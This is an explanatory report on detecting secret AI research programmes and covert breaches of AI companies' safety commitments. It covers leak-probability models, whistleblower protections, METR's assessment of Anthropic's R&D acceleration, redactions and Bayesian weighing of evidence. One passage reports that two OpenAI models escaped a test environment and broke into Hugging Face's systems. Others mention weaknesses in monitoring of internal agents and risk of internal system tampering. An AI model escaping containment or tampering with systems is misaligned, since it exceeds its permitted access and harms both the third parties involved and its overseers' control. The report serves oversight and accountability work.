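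1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. He assumed that the chance of exposure was at least one half by the time each secret came out, and calculated p from that. The lowest estimate, about 4 in a million, came from the NSA's PRISM programme for collecting internet data, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013.

With that value and 125,000 people, the size of the atomic bomb project at its peak, the expression in square brackets is about 0.40 and the chance of exposure within three years is about 70%. With 500 people, the chance is 0.6%. The bomb project stayed secret from the public for about three years, but this is a weak test of the model because most of its workers did not know what they were making. Soviet spies did learn about the project, and the public would not necessarily hear of a leak to a rival government.

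The result depends heavily on p. Grimes's other cases were the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and misleading forensic work at the FBI. Tuskegee gives almost the same p as PRISM, but the FBI case gives 245 in a million, about 60 times as high. A programme could involve about 2,500 people at the low value, but only about 40 at the high one, and still keep the chance of exposure below 5% for five years.

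Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that all three cases are secrets that were exposed. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, so p may be too high. Grimes accepts that this bias is possible but thinks his other choices more than offset it. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 NSA staff, although far fewer would have known about the programme, and overcounting makes p too low.

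The NSA's warrantless surveillance after 2001 allows a better count, because the inspectors general recorded how many people were cleared to know about it. With their figure of 3,033 people and the four years and two months before the first newspaper story, Grimes's method gives a yearly leak probability per person (p) of about 60 in a million. This estimate still rests on one exposed case, but it is 15 times the value he used.

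| People who know | Chance of exposure in 3 years, p = 4 in a million | p = 60 in a million | p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 70% | 95% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 4% | 39% | 79% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 8% | 29% |
| 50 | 0.06% | 0.9% | 4% |

The two 95% figures are an artefact of the formula. The expression in brackets can never exceed 1, so the three-year chance is capped at 95% however many people know.

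The model also treats people as identical and independent, which they are not. Many people in the Soviet weapons programme believed the Americans were cheating too, and a shared belief like that can keep thousands of people quiet at once. Grimes notes that p will vary with how committed people are to the secret.

Hagen also points out that the people who exposed Grimes's three cases worked for the institutions involved but were not running the schemes. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, found bad science in the FBI laboratory where he worked and wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before he exposed it. In an AI company, the person who talks might be an engineer outside the secret project who wonders why a block of chips is always busy.

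### Fewer people, and many of them worried

Automation could make AI secrets easier to keep. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI development, and a secret project would need only some of them. If AI agents let the project shrink from 500 people to 50, the chance of exposure would fall about tenfold, provided each person's chance of exposing it is low. Scher notes that once AI can do all of the research, a project needs only compute.

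Shrinking an existing team would do less to protect a secret than starting with a small one, because people who leave still know it. Grimes's original equations let the cumulative chance of exposure fall as a group shrank, which is impossible. A reader pointed this out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), and Grimes fixed it in *Correction* (2016). People who turn down an invitation to join also know something, so more people could talk than are on the team.

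A smaller staff could still leak more if its members fear what they are building. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies warned in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

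The signers asked Washington to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a pause. They included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). A week later, *STATEMENT* (2026), from Rep. Gottheimer's office, put the number of signers above 1,300.

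Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* suggests that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter by the first evening, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. At Anthropic's rate, a random group of 50 employees would almost certainly include a signer, but the staff of a secret project would not be chosen at random, and a manager could use the published names to decide whom not to tell. Anonymous signers would be harder to avoid. A first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows that 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous.

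Signing the statement is weak evidence that someone would report a breach, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it and their employees took little risk by signing. The signers also disagree with one another, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. One signer, Alex Zhao of OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same fear might keep a worried researcher quiet if they believed that China was cheating.

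Researchers have raised similar concerns in private interviews. Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and universities for *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, and 20 of them ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Half of those with a clear view expected companies to keep their most capable models for internal use. Some thought insiders would leak major advances, but people willing to leak an impressive result might not report a broken safety commitment.

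### Where an AI company's employee can report

California's SB 53 protects any employee of a frontier developer who reports a suspected violation of the act to the authorities, including a false statement about safety or a failure to follow the company's published framework. It also protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear how many employees count as covered.

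If a company's framework promised safety tests before any extensive internal use of a new model and managers secretly skipped them, an engineer with reasonable cause to believe this could tell the attorney general. The act would forbid the company to retaliate. An Anthropic engineer who saw colleagues break the company's 14-day wait would have a weaker claim to protection, because the wait is only a public promise by its chief executive. The engineer might have to argue that Anthropic had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

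The catastrophic-danger route would rarely help employees. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the risk to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Using AI to speed up research doesn't directly hurt anyone, so an employee would have to explain how a faster training programme could lead to a particular disaster.

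The act does not protect contractors, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. An earlier version of the bill covered them, but legislators removed them, according to a California Assembly analysis. The labour commissioner can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though LawAI notes that an employee can also sue for damages. Reports from covered employees are exempt from California's public records law, so the state could learn of a breach long before the public.

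Federal proposals would extend whistleblower protection beyond California. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would bar companies from punishing staff for reporting AI security vulnerabilities or violations. In mid-2026, the tracker wtfvote.us listed no action on the bill since its referral to a committee. A House discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also has a section against retaliation.

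Contracts can discourage people from talking even when the law protects them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but their own companies, according to The Hill. Their requests included an anonymous way to reach regulators and independent organisations (VentureBeat, *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). A month earlier, Vox had reported that OpenAI could cancel the shares of departing staff who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. OpenAI then dropped the terms.

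SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop covered employees from going to the attorney general or a federal authority. It does not protect employees who talk to a journalist or a foreign inspector.

### Staff with security clearances

People in a classified programme have fewer options. Since 1998, employees and contractors of American intelligence agencies have been able to take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, but they risk prison if they give the same information to a newspaper. The inspector general has 14 days to judge whether the concern is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress.

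An urgent concern can be a serious abuse or a violation of law, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. A researcher who thought a lawful AI programme was moving recklessly fast might therefore have no urgent concern to report. A treaty violation would be much more likely to qualify, unless lawyers had concluded in a secret opinion that the treaty did not apply. The inspector general would also need access to the programme, which took ten months for the NSA's warrantless surveillance.

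SB 53 would not fill this gap, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. If a government ran the secret programme inside a company, its officials could also tell employees that going to California's attorney general would disclose classified information. A classified programme is probably less likely to leak than an ordinary company with the same number of people.

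### Encouraging people to come forward

Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify limits on AI research puts whistleblowers first among the methods for finding covert projects. It includes several other measures that rely on people.

| Measure | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pay people who report violations | The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10–30% of the penalties it collects, over $2 billion since 2010 | Money also attracts false reports |
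| Offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families | Cold War defectors | They must first get out of the country |
| Interview researchers and officials | Inspectors can interview staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention | People may be afraid to answer |
| Have several employees from different divisions sign statements of compliance | American executives certify company accounts and face criminal penalties for lying | A skilled cheater can choose who signs |
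| Use lie detectors | The CIA and NSA test their staff | Nobody has shown that they screen people reliably |
| Pose as recruiters for a secret project | Police stings | They can spread distrust among honest researchers |

Rewards for reporting violations would need to be large. A reward of 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $300,000, which is little to a researcher with valuable shares in the company. When a government cheats, there may be no fine to share, so other governments would have to pay the reward. They could discourage invented stories by paying only after they confirm a report.

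Asylum matters most for people in countries that would imprison them or threaten their relatives. It would have to be available quickly, since a researcher who waits at home for a decision could be in danger. Even in California, SB 53 doesn't protect relatives, and LawAI notes that both members of a couple there often work in AI.

Signed statements of compliance take little effort to obtain. Scher expects them to fail against a highly competent adversary, but they would force several people to choose between refusing to sign and lying, and a signed lie can later become evidence. Leaders could also order staff to report forbidden work. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, told all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. Their answers filled nearly 700 pages, parts of which reached the press and Congress within two years. Such an order is little use if the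 leader who gives it is running the secret programme.

Interviews would work best as a routine, because if inspectors questioned only people they suspected, everyone would know who had talked to them. Field proposes that the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, regularly interview researchers at the leading companies and keep their answers anonymous. Regular interviews would also let inspectors compare accounts. Scher suggests that under a treaty, an official from the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by inspectors. The official's presence could easily intimidate the researcher if their country's government was hiding the programme.

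Scher warns that governments could use verification as a cover for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. This risk is small for whistleblower protections but much larger for monitoring researchers' devices or running stings.

Most of these measures are ready to use, unlike many of the technical checks on chips, but they depend on someone deciding to speak in time. Inspectors can interview the same researchers every month rather than only wait for a whistleblower to come forward.

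## What companies disclose and outsiders can inspect

People who follow an AI company only through the models it sells learn about its research late. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that it had two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2. Its researchers were already using Model 2, the more capable one, to write software and automate engineering, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The *Risk Report* assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, so the public learned of Model 2 about a month later.

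Outsiders who see only a company's released models can draw the wrong conclusion about its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's released models alone are consistent with progress jumping once, with the first Mythos model, and then continuing at its old pace. When the unreleased models are included, that explanation no longer fits, and a lasting acceleration looks much more likely.

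In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report that 17 of 25 researchers expected AI companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on what companies would do, 10 expected internal use, 4 expected a public release, and 6 thought it would depend on factors such as company culture. "Internal" generally meant withheld from the market, but not necessarily from the government, so the researchers were not predicting secret breaches of safety commitments.

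The most common reason for expecting companies to use models internally rather than sell them was that selling would help competitors. The second most common was the shortage of compute. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. A start-up founder disagreed, arguing that companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue. Anthropic has since used unreleased models in its research while continuing to sell new ones.

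The sample is too small and selective to represent AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, who may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten of them came through professional connections or other participants' recommendations. Even a random sample of 25 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, when AI did much less research than it does now. Claude sorted the answers into categories.

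### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

The evaluator METR examined the work itself much more closely. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on what METR called unprecedented access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

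METR's main public measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR knew when most Anthropic employees could start using the unreleased models, so it could put them on the same timeline as released ones. It then compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. To use invented numbers, if the index rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one would be 1.9.

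METR estimated the ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

METR also considered evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. How far the gains extend to open-ended work is uncertain.

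Outsiders can infer more from the published figure. Cotra (2026) used it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

In the example in Anthropic's policy, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, and a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain. If compute still only triples, efficiency has to rise 27-fold, which is three normal years of research gains in one. Cotra allows for uncertainty by assuming research has to speed up by a factor of 2 to 3. In a simple model where researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the speed of research grows with the square root of labour, so AI would have to multiply labour by 4 to 9. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra settled on roughly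 10, close to the 12-fold speed-up that staff reported in informal polls.

The agreement is interesting but not strong confirmation, since METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's result depends on a simple model. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks that outsiders could have used to test some of Cotra's assumptions, but Anthropic redacted them.

### Two versions of one risk report

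On the day it published the assessment, METR also criticised how Anthropic had described the acceleration in August. In the public Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

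METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that calling this roughly 2 would have been more informative than calling it less than 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

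Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so the company was not publishing a very different number from the one it held privately. But the statement left out the most important uncertainty, which was how close the figure was to the threshold of 2. Readers had to wait about 16 weeks after 15 July for an outside assessment of that. If progress were moving at double speed, those 16 weeks would bring more than seven months of progress at the old pace.

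Outsiders can sometimes find weaknesses in a company's argument without seeing its secrets. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and questionable framing. Anthropic's report also relied substantially on unpublished evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly complained that almost nothing was public about the survey behind the company's fourfold productivity figure.

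### Why a reasonable redaction still causes a problem

METR wrote in its November assessment that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers speed up their research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that outsiders would find METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions for the same reason and because the missing details had commercial value.

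AI companies have good safety reasons, as well as commercial ones, to keep some details of their research secret. If Anthropic has found a way to double the speed of AI research, publishing the method could spread the acceleration that its chief executive wants to slow. People who fear recursive self-improvement therefore have reason to want some details withheld.

However, the same redactions prevent readers from checking whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them. METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

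That makes METR's independence important. It took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

A second evaluator could read the unredacted evidence without revealing it to competitors. Congress could also subpoena Anthropic for it, a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Mowshowitz supports. More people would then know the secrets, so the evidence would need strong protection.

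*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published before the November assessment, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. It accepts that some redactions are necessary. The difficulty in the November assessment is that the company with the most to lose also decided what to redact.

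### Who controls the evidence

Other sources could reveal different parts of a secret programme, and the company has at least some control over most of them.

| Source | What it could reveal | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator | Internal data, tools and staff accounts | The evaluator reaches the conclusions; the company grants access and may redact |
| Auditor | Whether the company followed a specified rule | The company hires the auditor, unless a law says otherwise |
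| System card | The abilities of a particular model | The company, including edits to outside contributions |
| Risk Report | Unreleased models and the company's safety argument | The company, with outside review in some cases |
| Securities filing | Developments that matter to investors | The company, under legal penalties for false statements |
| Journalism | What insiders or leaked documents reveal | Reporters and their sources |

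Embedded evaluators probably have the best chance of noticing undisclosed work. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic could still require some redactions. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* ("Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-level access, with no veto over publishing risk analysis") (2026) reports that their access was close to that of the company's own risk team.

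These are better terms than METR had for an earlier review, which it based solely on Anthropic's internal Risk Report. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could have vetoed that review but made no redactions. Examples in the internal report that were missing from the public one led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

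Evaluators with employee-like access could still miss a secret project, because a company can keep employees out of it too. They would need to know the project existed before they could ask about it. Repeated access also matters, because it lets evaluators check whether problems have been fixed. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents during a three-week exercise. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected the working system, but METR had not verified this.

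Auditors are most useful when they have a precise rule to check. Cotra argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control are too vague to verify, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing better evidence. A promise such as Anthropic's 14-day wait is better suited to an audit. If the company recorded in advance when the wait would begin and which uses it would forbid, an auditor could compare those records with logs of what the model did.

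System cards offer a narrower view. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research before Anthropic released the model in September. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and scores on 212 benchmarks. It also had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Such an assessment can show that a company has underestimated a model, but it would not reveal a model the company never mentioned.

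Securities filings can reveal a change that a company might otherwise announce later. Three days before METR's assessment, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon cross its acceleration threshold. Cotra concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed it already. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had. However, a filing may omit a secret project that the company's managers consider too small to affect the business.

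Journalists can investigate without waiting for a company's next report. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) covered a report in October that offered a rare look at how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are working to build self-improving AI. Both had already announced that goal, but they keep secret how they are pursuing it and how far they have got, which outsiders need to know to judge whether a threshold is close.

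All of this evidence concerns a few companies. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, but not xAI or any Chinese developer. A company that admits no evaluators will have fewer embarrassing findings published about it, but that is not evidence that it is behaving better.

### A safety gap that came to light late

Anthropic's August Risk Report also disclosed that, for 11 months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company also downgraded its verdict from February.

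The 11 months must have begun by September 2025, so the public learned of the problem at least 11 months after it started. This was a failure of safeguards, not secret work on self-improvement, but it shows that a large problem can stay out of public view for months even at a company that publishes regular risk reports.

Whether a late disclosure is a cover-up depends partly on when the company learned of the problem. If Anthropic's staff discovered the missing filters shortly before the August report, the failure was in monitoring. It would be much more serious if managers had known for months and left the problem out of an earlier report. An investigator would therefore want the date when someone first noticed the problem, as well as the dates when it began and became public.

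### Ordinary secrecy and concealment

Companies have good reasons to keep most of their research private, so secrecy alone is little evidence of a breach. It is more suspicious when the withheld fact would be useless to a competitor. A company might keep a training method private because it could help a rival build a better model. But protecting trade secrets would be a poor reason for Anthropic to refuse to tell an auditor whether its staff used a new model for forbidden research during the 14-day wait, since the answer would not help a rival.

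A company protecting trade secrets can show them to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, whereas one concealing a breach has to hide the evidence from evaluators, regulators and probably many of its own safety staff. Anthropic's handling of the August report looks more like ordinary secrecy, because METR saw the private version and could publicly criticise how it differed from the public one.

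Internal records that contradict a public statement would be much stronger evidence. For example, logs might show agents using a new model to improve its successor while the company was telling the public it did not yet use the model for such research. Investigators would still need to rule out a mistake, such as a team not hearing about the restriction. Altered logs, or managers repeating the false statement after staff had corrected them, would make an innocent explanation much less likely.

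Another warning sign is a company refusing access it had promised. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the subject. A full account of compute is one of the records in which a forbidden training run would be hardest to hide. But nothing public suggests that Anthropic was hiding one, and it had a plausible innocent reason for dropping the check, since it considers information about compute commercially sensitive.

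The company could reduce the suspicion by letting another evaluator do the check and publish only whether the totals matched its statements. If it refused that too but still claimed that outsiders had verified its restraint, concealment would become more plausible. Evaluators therefore need the right to publish which checks a company refused, even when they cannot publish what they saw.

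## Weighing the evidence

When a company refuses a check, or a year of inspections finds nothing, an assessor should change their estimate of how likely it is that someone is secretly breaking a commitment. They can use Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, to work out how much to change it.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Then

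new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 makes the claim more probable, a ratio below 1 makes it less probable, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor starts with a 10% probability that a rival is covertly breaching an agreement. Inspectors then carry out a search that would find a real breach 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time if there were no breach. They find nothing. A cheating rival would produce that result 20% of the time and an honest one 95% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 0.21 gives odds of about 0.023, or a probability of about 2.3%.

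If the search would find a real breach only 20% of the time, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84. Finding nothing then lowers the probability only to about 8.6%.

| Chance that the search finds a real breach | Probability after finding nothing | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

The search in the last row raises an alarm equally often whether or not anyone is cheating, so it is worthless.

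Finding no sign of a secret programme is therefore informative only where detection is strong. If analysts search satellite images of a country and find no undeclared data centre, that is good evidence against a large, ordinary one but much weaker evidence against one that has been deliberately hidden. Baker and colleagues expect data centres that are underwater or otherwise concealed and well guarded to be hard to detect through inspections and images. The power supply might not reveal such a site either, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, as Scher and Thiergart point out.

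Repeating a weak search helps if each attempt has a fresh chance of success. Five independent searches of the 20% kind, all finding nothing, would lower the probability from 10% to about 4.5%. But five satellite passes over a data centre inside a mountain count as only one search, because the mountain hides it each time.

The starting probability matters too. Someone who began at 30% would still be at about 8% after the strong search found nothing. So two careful people can read the same inspection report and disagree about what it implies, and they will make more progress if each states their starting probability.

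### What particular observations are worth

Nobody has measured likelihood ratios for secret AI programmes, so quoting one to two decimal places would be false precision. An assessor can often say, though, whether an observation is about equally likely with or without cheating, a few times more likely with it, or more than ten times more likely. The assessor can then calculate the probability of cheating at both ends of a plausible range of ratios. If that probability starts at 10%, a ratio of 2 raises it to 18% and a ratio of 5 raises it to 36%. Either result would justify asking for an inspection, but not making a public accusation.

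The harder part is choosing which explanations to compare. The main alternative to a covert breach is usually lawful secrecy. A guarded building full of AI chips is much more likely if the owner is secretly breaching an agreement than if it has no secret programme, but it is just as likely if the owner is doing classified work that no agreement forbids.

| Observation | Does it separate a covert breach from lawful secrecy? | What else would explain it | Rough likelihood ratio |
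|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained capability jump | Barely; it shows progress, not which rule the work broke | Copying a rival's model, a new method, practice on the test questions | 1 to 3 |
| Missing chips | Only if an agreement requires owners to declare them | Poor records, resale, smuggling for ordinary commercial use | 1 to 3; higher for a large block under a strict agreement |
| Credible insider | Yes, if the person knows both the work and the rule | A grudge, a reward, a misunderstood exemption, invention | 3 to well over 10 |
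| Refused inspection | Partly, if the inspectors had an agreed right to enter | Legal military secrets, trade secrets, national pride | 1 to 5 |
| Public denial | No | The denial is true | About 1 |

These ranges are judgements, and the details of a case can push an observation outside them.

Capability jumps deserve more suspicion than their low ratio suggests, because they are among the few signs that outsiders can check. Scher lists tests for unexplained gains as a possible way to verify a research ban. But a gain may come from another developer's work. Mahmood (2026) told a US House committee that all the major American AI companies had accused Chinese companies of "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. A sudden improvement in a Chinese model might therefore be the result of copying, which doesn't require a secret research programme.

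Even without an agreement to evade, there are millions of AI chips that researchers have not traced to a named company. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute about 1.1 million of these to China.

An insider's claims are generally more credible when the insider risks a lot by making them. Beri and Baker (2026) found that only 13% of the past whistleblowers they studied had reported anonymously and that 57–67% had suffered retaliation. A named engineer who expects to lose a career has less reason to invent a story than someone who expects a reward. The risk of retaliation also makes an absence of whistleblowers weak evidence that no secret programme exists, since people who knew about one may have decided not to take that risk.

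A denial can deserve more weight than the table suggests if it is specific and risky to make. A company risks nothing by saying "We take our commitments seriously". If it signs a statement that no model above a certain size was trained between two dates, investigators can check the claim, and prosecutors can use it if it is false.

### Two opposite mistakes about Iraq

American intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991, then in 2002 claimed that Iraq had programmes that did not exist. The fullest official account is *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb.

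In November 1990 the intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer than almost anyone expected. They had also thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but Iraq later admitted to 30,165 litres. In effect, they had treated the lack of evidence from a weak search as if the search had been strong.

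The surprise made analysts determined not to be fooled again. In October 2002 the agencies declared with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Both judgements were false, and the commission called the agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements about these weapons, as quoted in Belfer Center's *Iraq WMD Commission*.

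**Shared sources.** Curveball, the defector who invented Iraq's mobile germ-weapons laboratories, was the source of almost 100 American intelligence reports. The foreign service that handled him refused to let the CIA question him directly until 2004. His reports also affected judgements about chemical weapons, which he had said nothing about. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had begun to think Iraq had few such weapons left. Curveball's reports made them reconsider, because they reasoned that a country hiding germ weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Allied governments shared their conclusions without naming their sources, so their agreement looked like independent confirmation.

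Under Bayes' rule, one witness's story with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises a probability of 10% to 36%. An analyst who mistakes three reports of that story for three independent witnesses will multiply 5 × 5 × 5 and arrive at 93%. The same mistake could easily happen with evidence about AI, if three newspapers quoted one anonymous engineer or several studies relied on the same count of chips.

Closer surveillance can also be mistaken for an increase in suspicious activity. The United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites from 2001 to 2002, but analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown and mistook some of the extra activity they saw for a real increase. As more people search for hidden data centres, reports of suspicious buildings will rise even if the number of secret programmes does not.

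The case that Iraq had a nuclear programme depended mainly on aluminium tubes it was trying to buy. CIA analysts stressed, correctly, that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. But they needed to ask whether the purchase was more likely if Iraq wanted centrifuges than if it wanted rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and they would have made poor centrifuges. The likelihood ratio was probably below 1, so the tubes should have counted slightly against a nuclear programme.

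When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a "cover story". An innocent Iraq would have said the same thing, so the denial should not have changed the CIA's estimate. The commission said analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved". This violates Bayes' rule, under which if one result of a test would raise an estimate, the opposite result has to lower it. In the worked example, the strong search raises an alarm 12.5% of the time. An alarm raises the estimate from 10% to 64%, and no alarm lowers it to 2.3%. The average of those two estimates, weighted by how often each result occurs, is the original 10%.

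Some claims about Chinese AI have the same flaw. Michael Kuiken, a member of the congressional commission that called for an American AGI programme, said of China, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain", according to The Washington Times (2025). He added that Americans should assume this "at all times". This may be a prudent rule for a defence planner, but it is useless as an estimate because nothing China published or failed to publish could change it.

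**Assumptions about motive.** Analysts did not seriously consider that Saddam Hussein might have given up his weapons. He had reason to destroy them to get UN sanctions lifted, but also reason to keep obstructing inspectors so that he looked strong at home and abroad. A 2006 CIA review, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained, blamed analysts for failing to see Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism". In passages that TIME reproduced, the review describes how Iraq secretly destroyed much of its undeclared material, along with the evidence for it. Iraq's later attempts at openness were genuine but clumsy, and they seemed to confirm that it was good at hiding things.

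Secrecy about AI could mislead outsiders in the same way. A government might close a laboratory to visitors to hide how few chips it has, and a company might withhold figures because its research agents are doing worse than investors believe.

The commission thought it was reasonable to suspect Iraq, given its record, and doubted that even a better understanding of Saddam's politics would have changed the agencies' conclusion. It criticised analysts for letting a fair starting assumption become so firm that they demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons, and for not telling policymakers how thin the evidence was.

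### A company breaching its own policy

Small lapses by AI companies are already on record, so the claim to assess is the more serious one that managers at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind are knowingly hiding work on AI that their company's own policy forbids or requires them to report.

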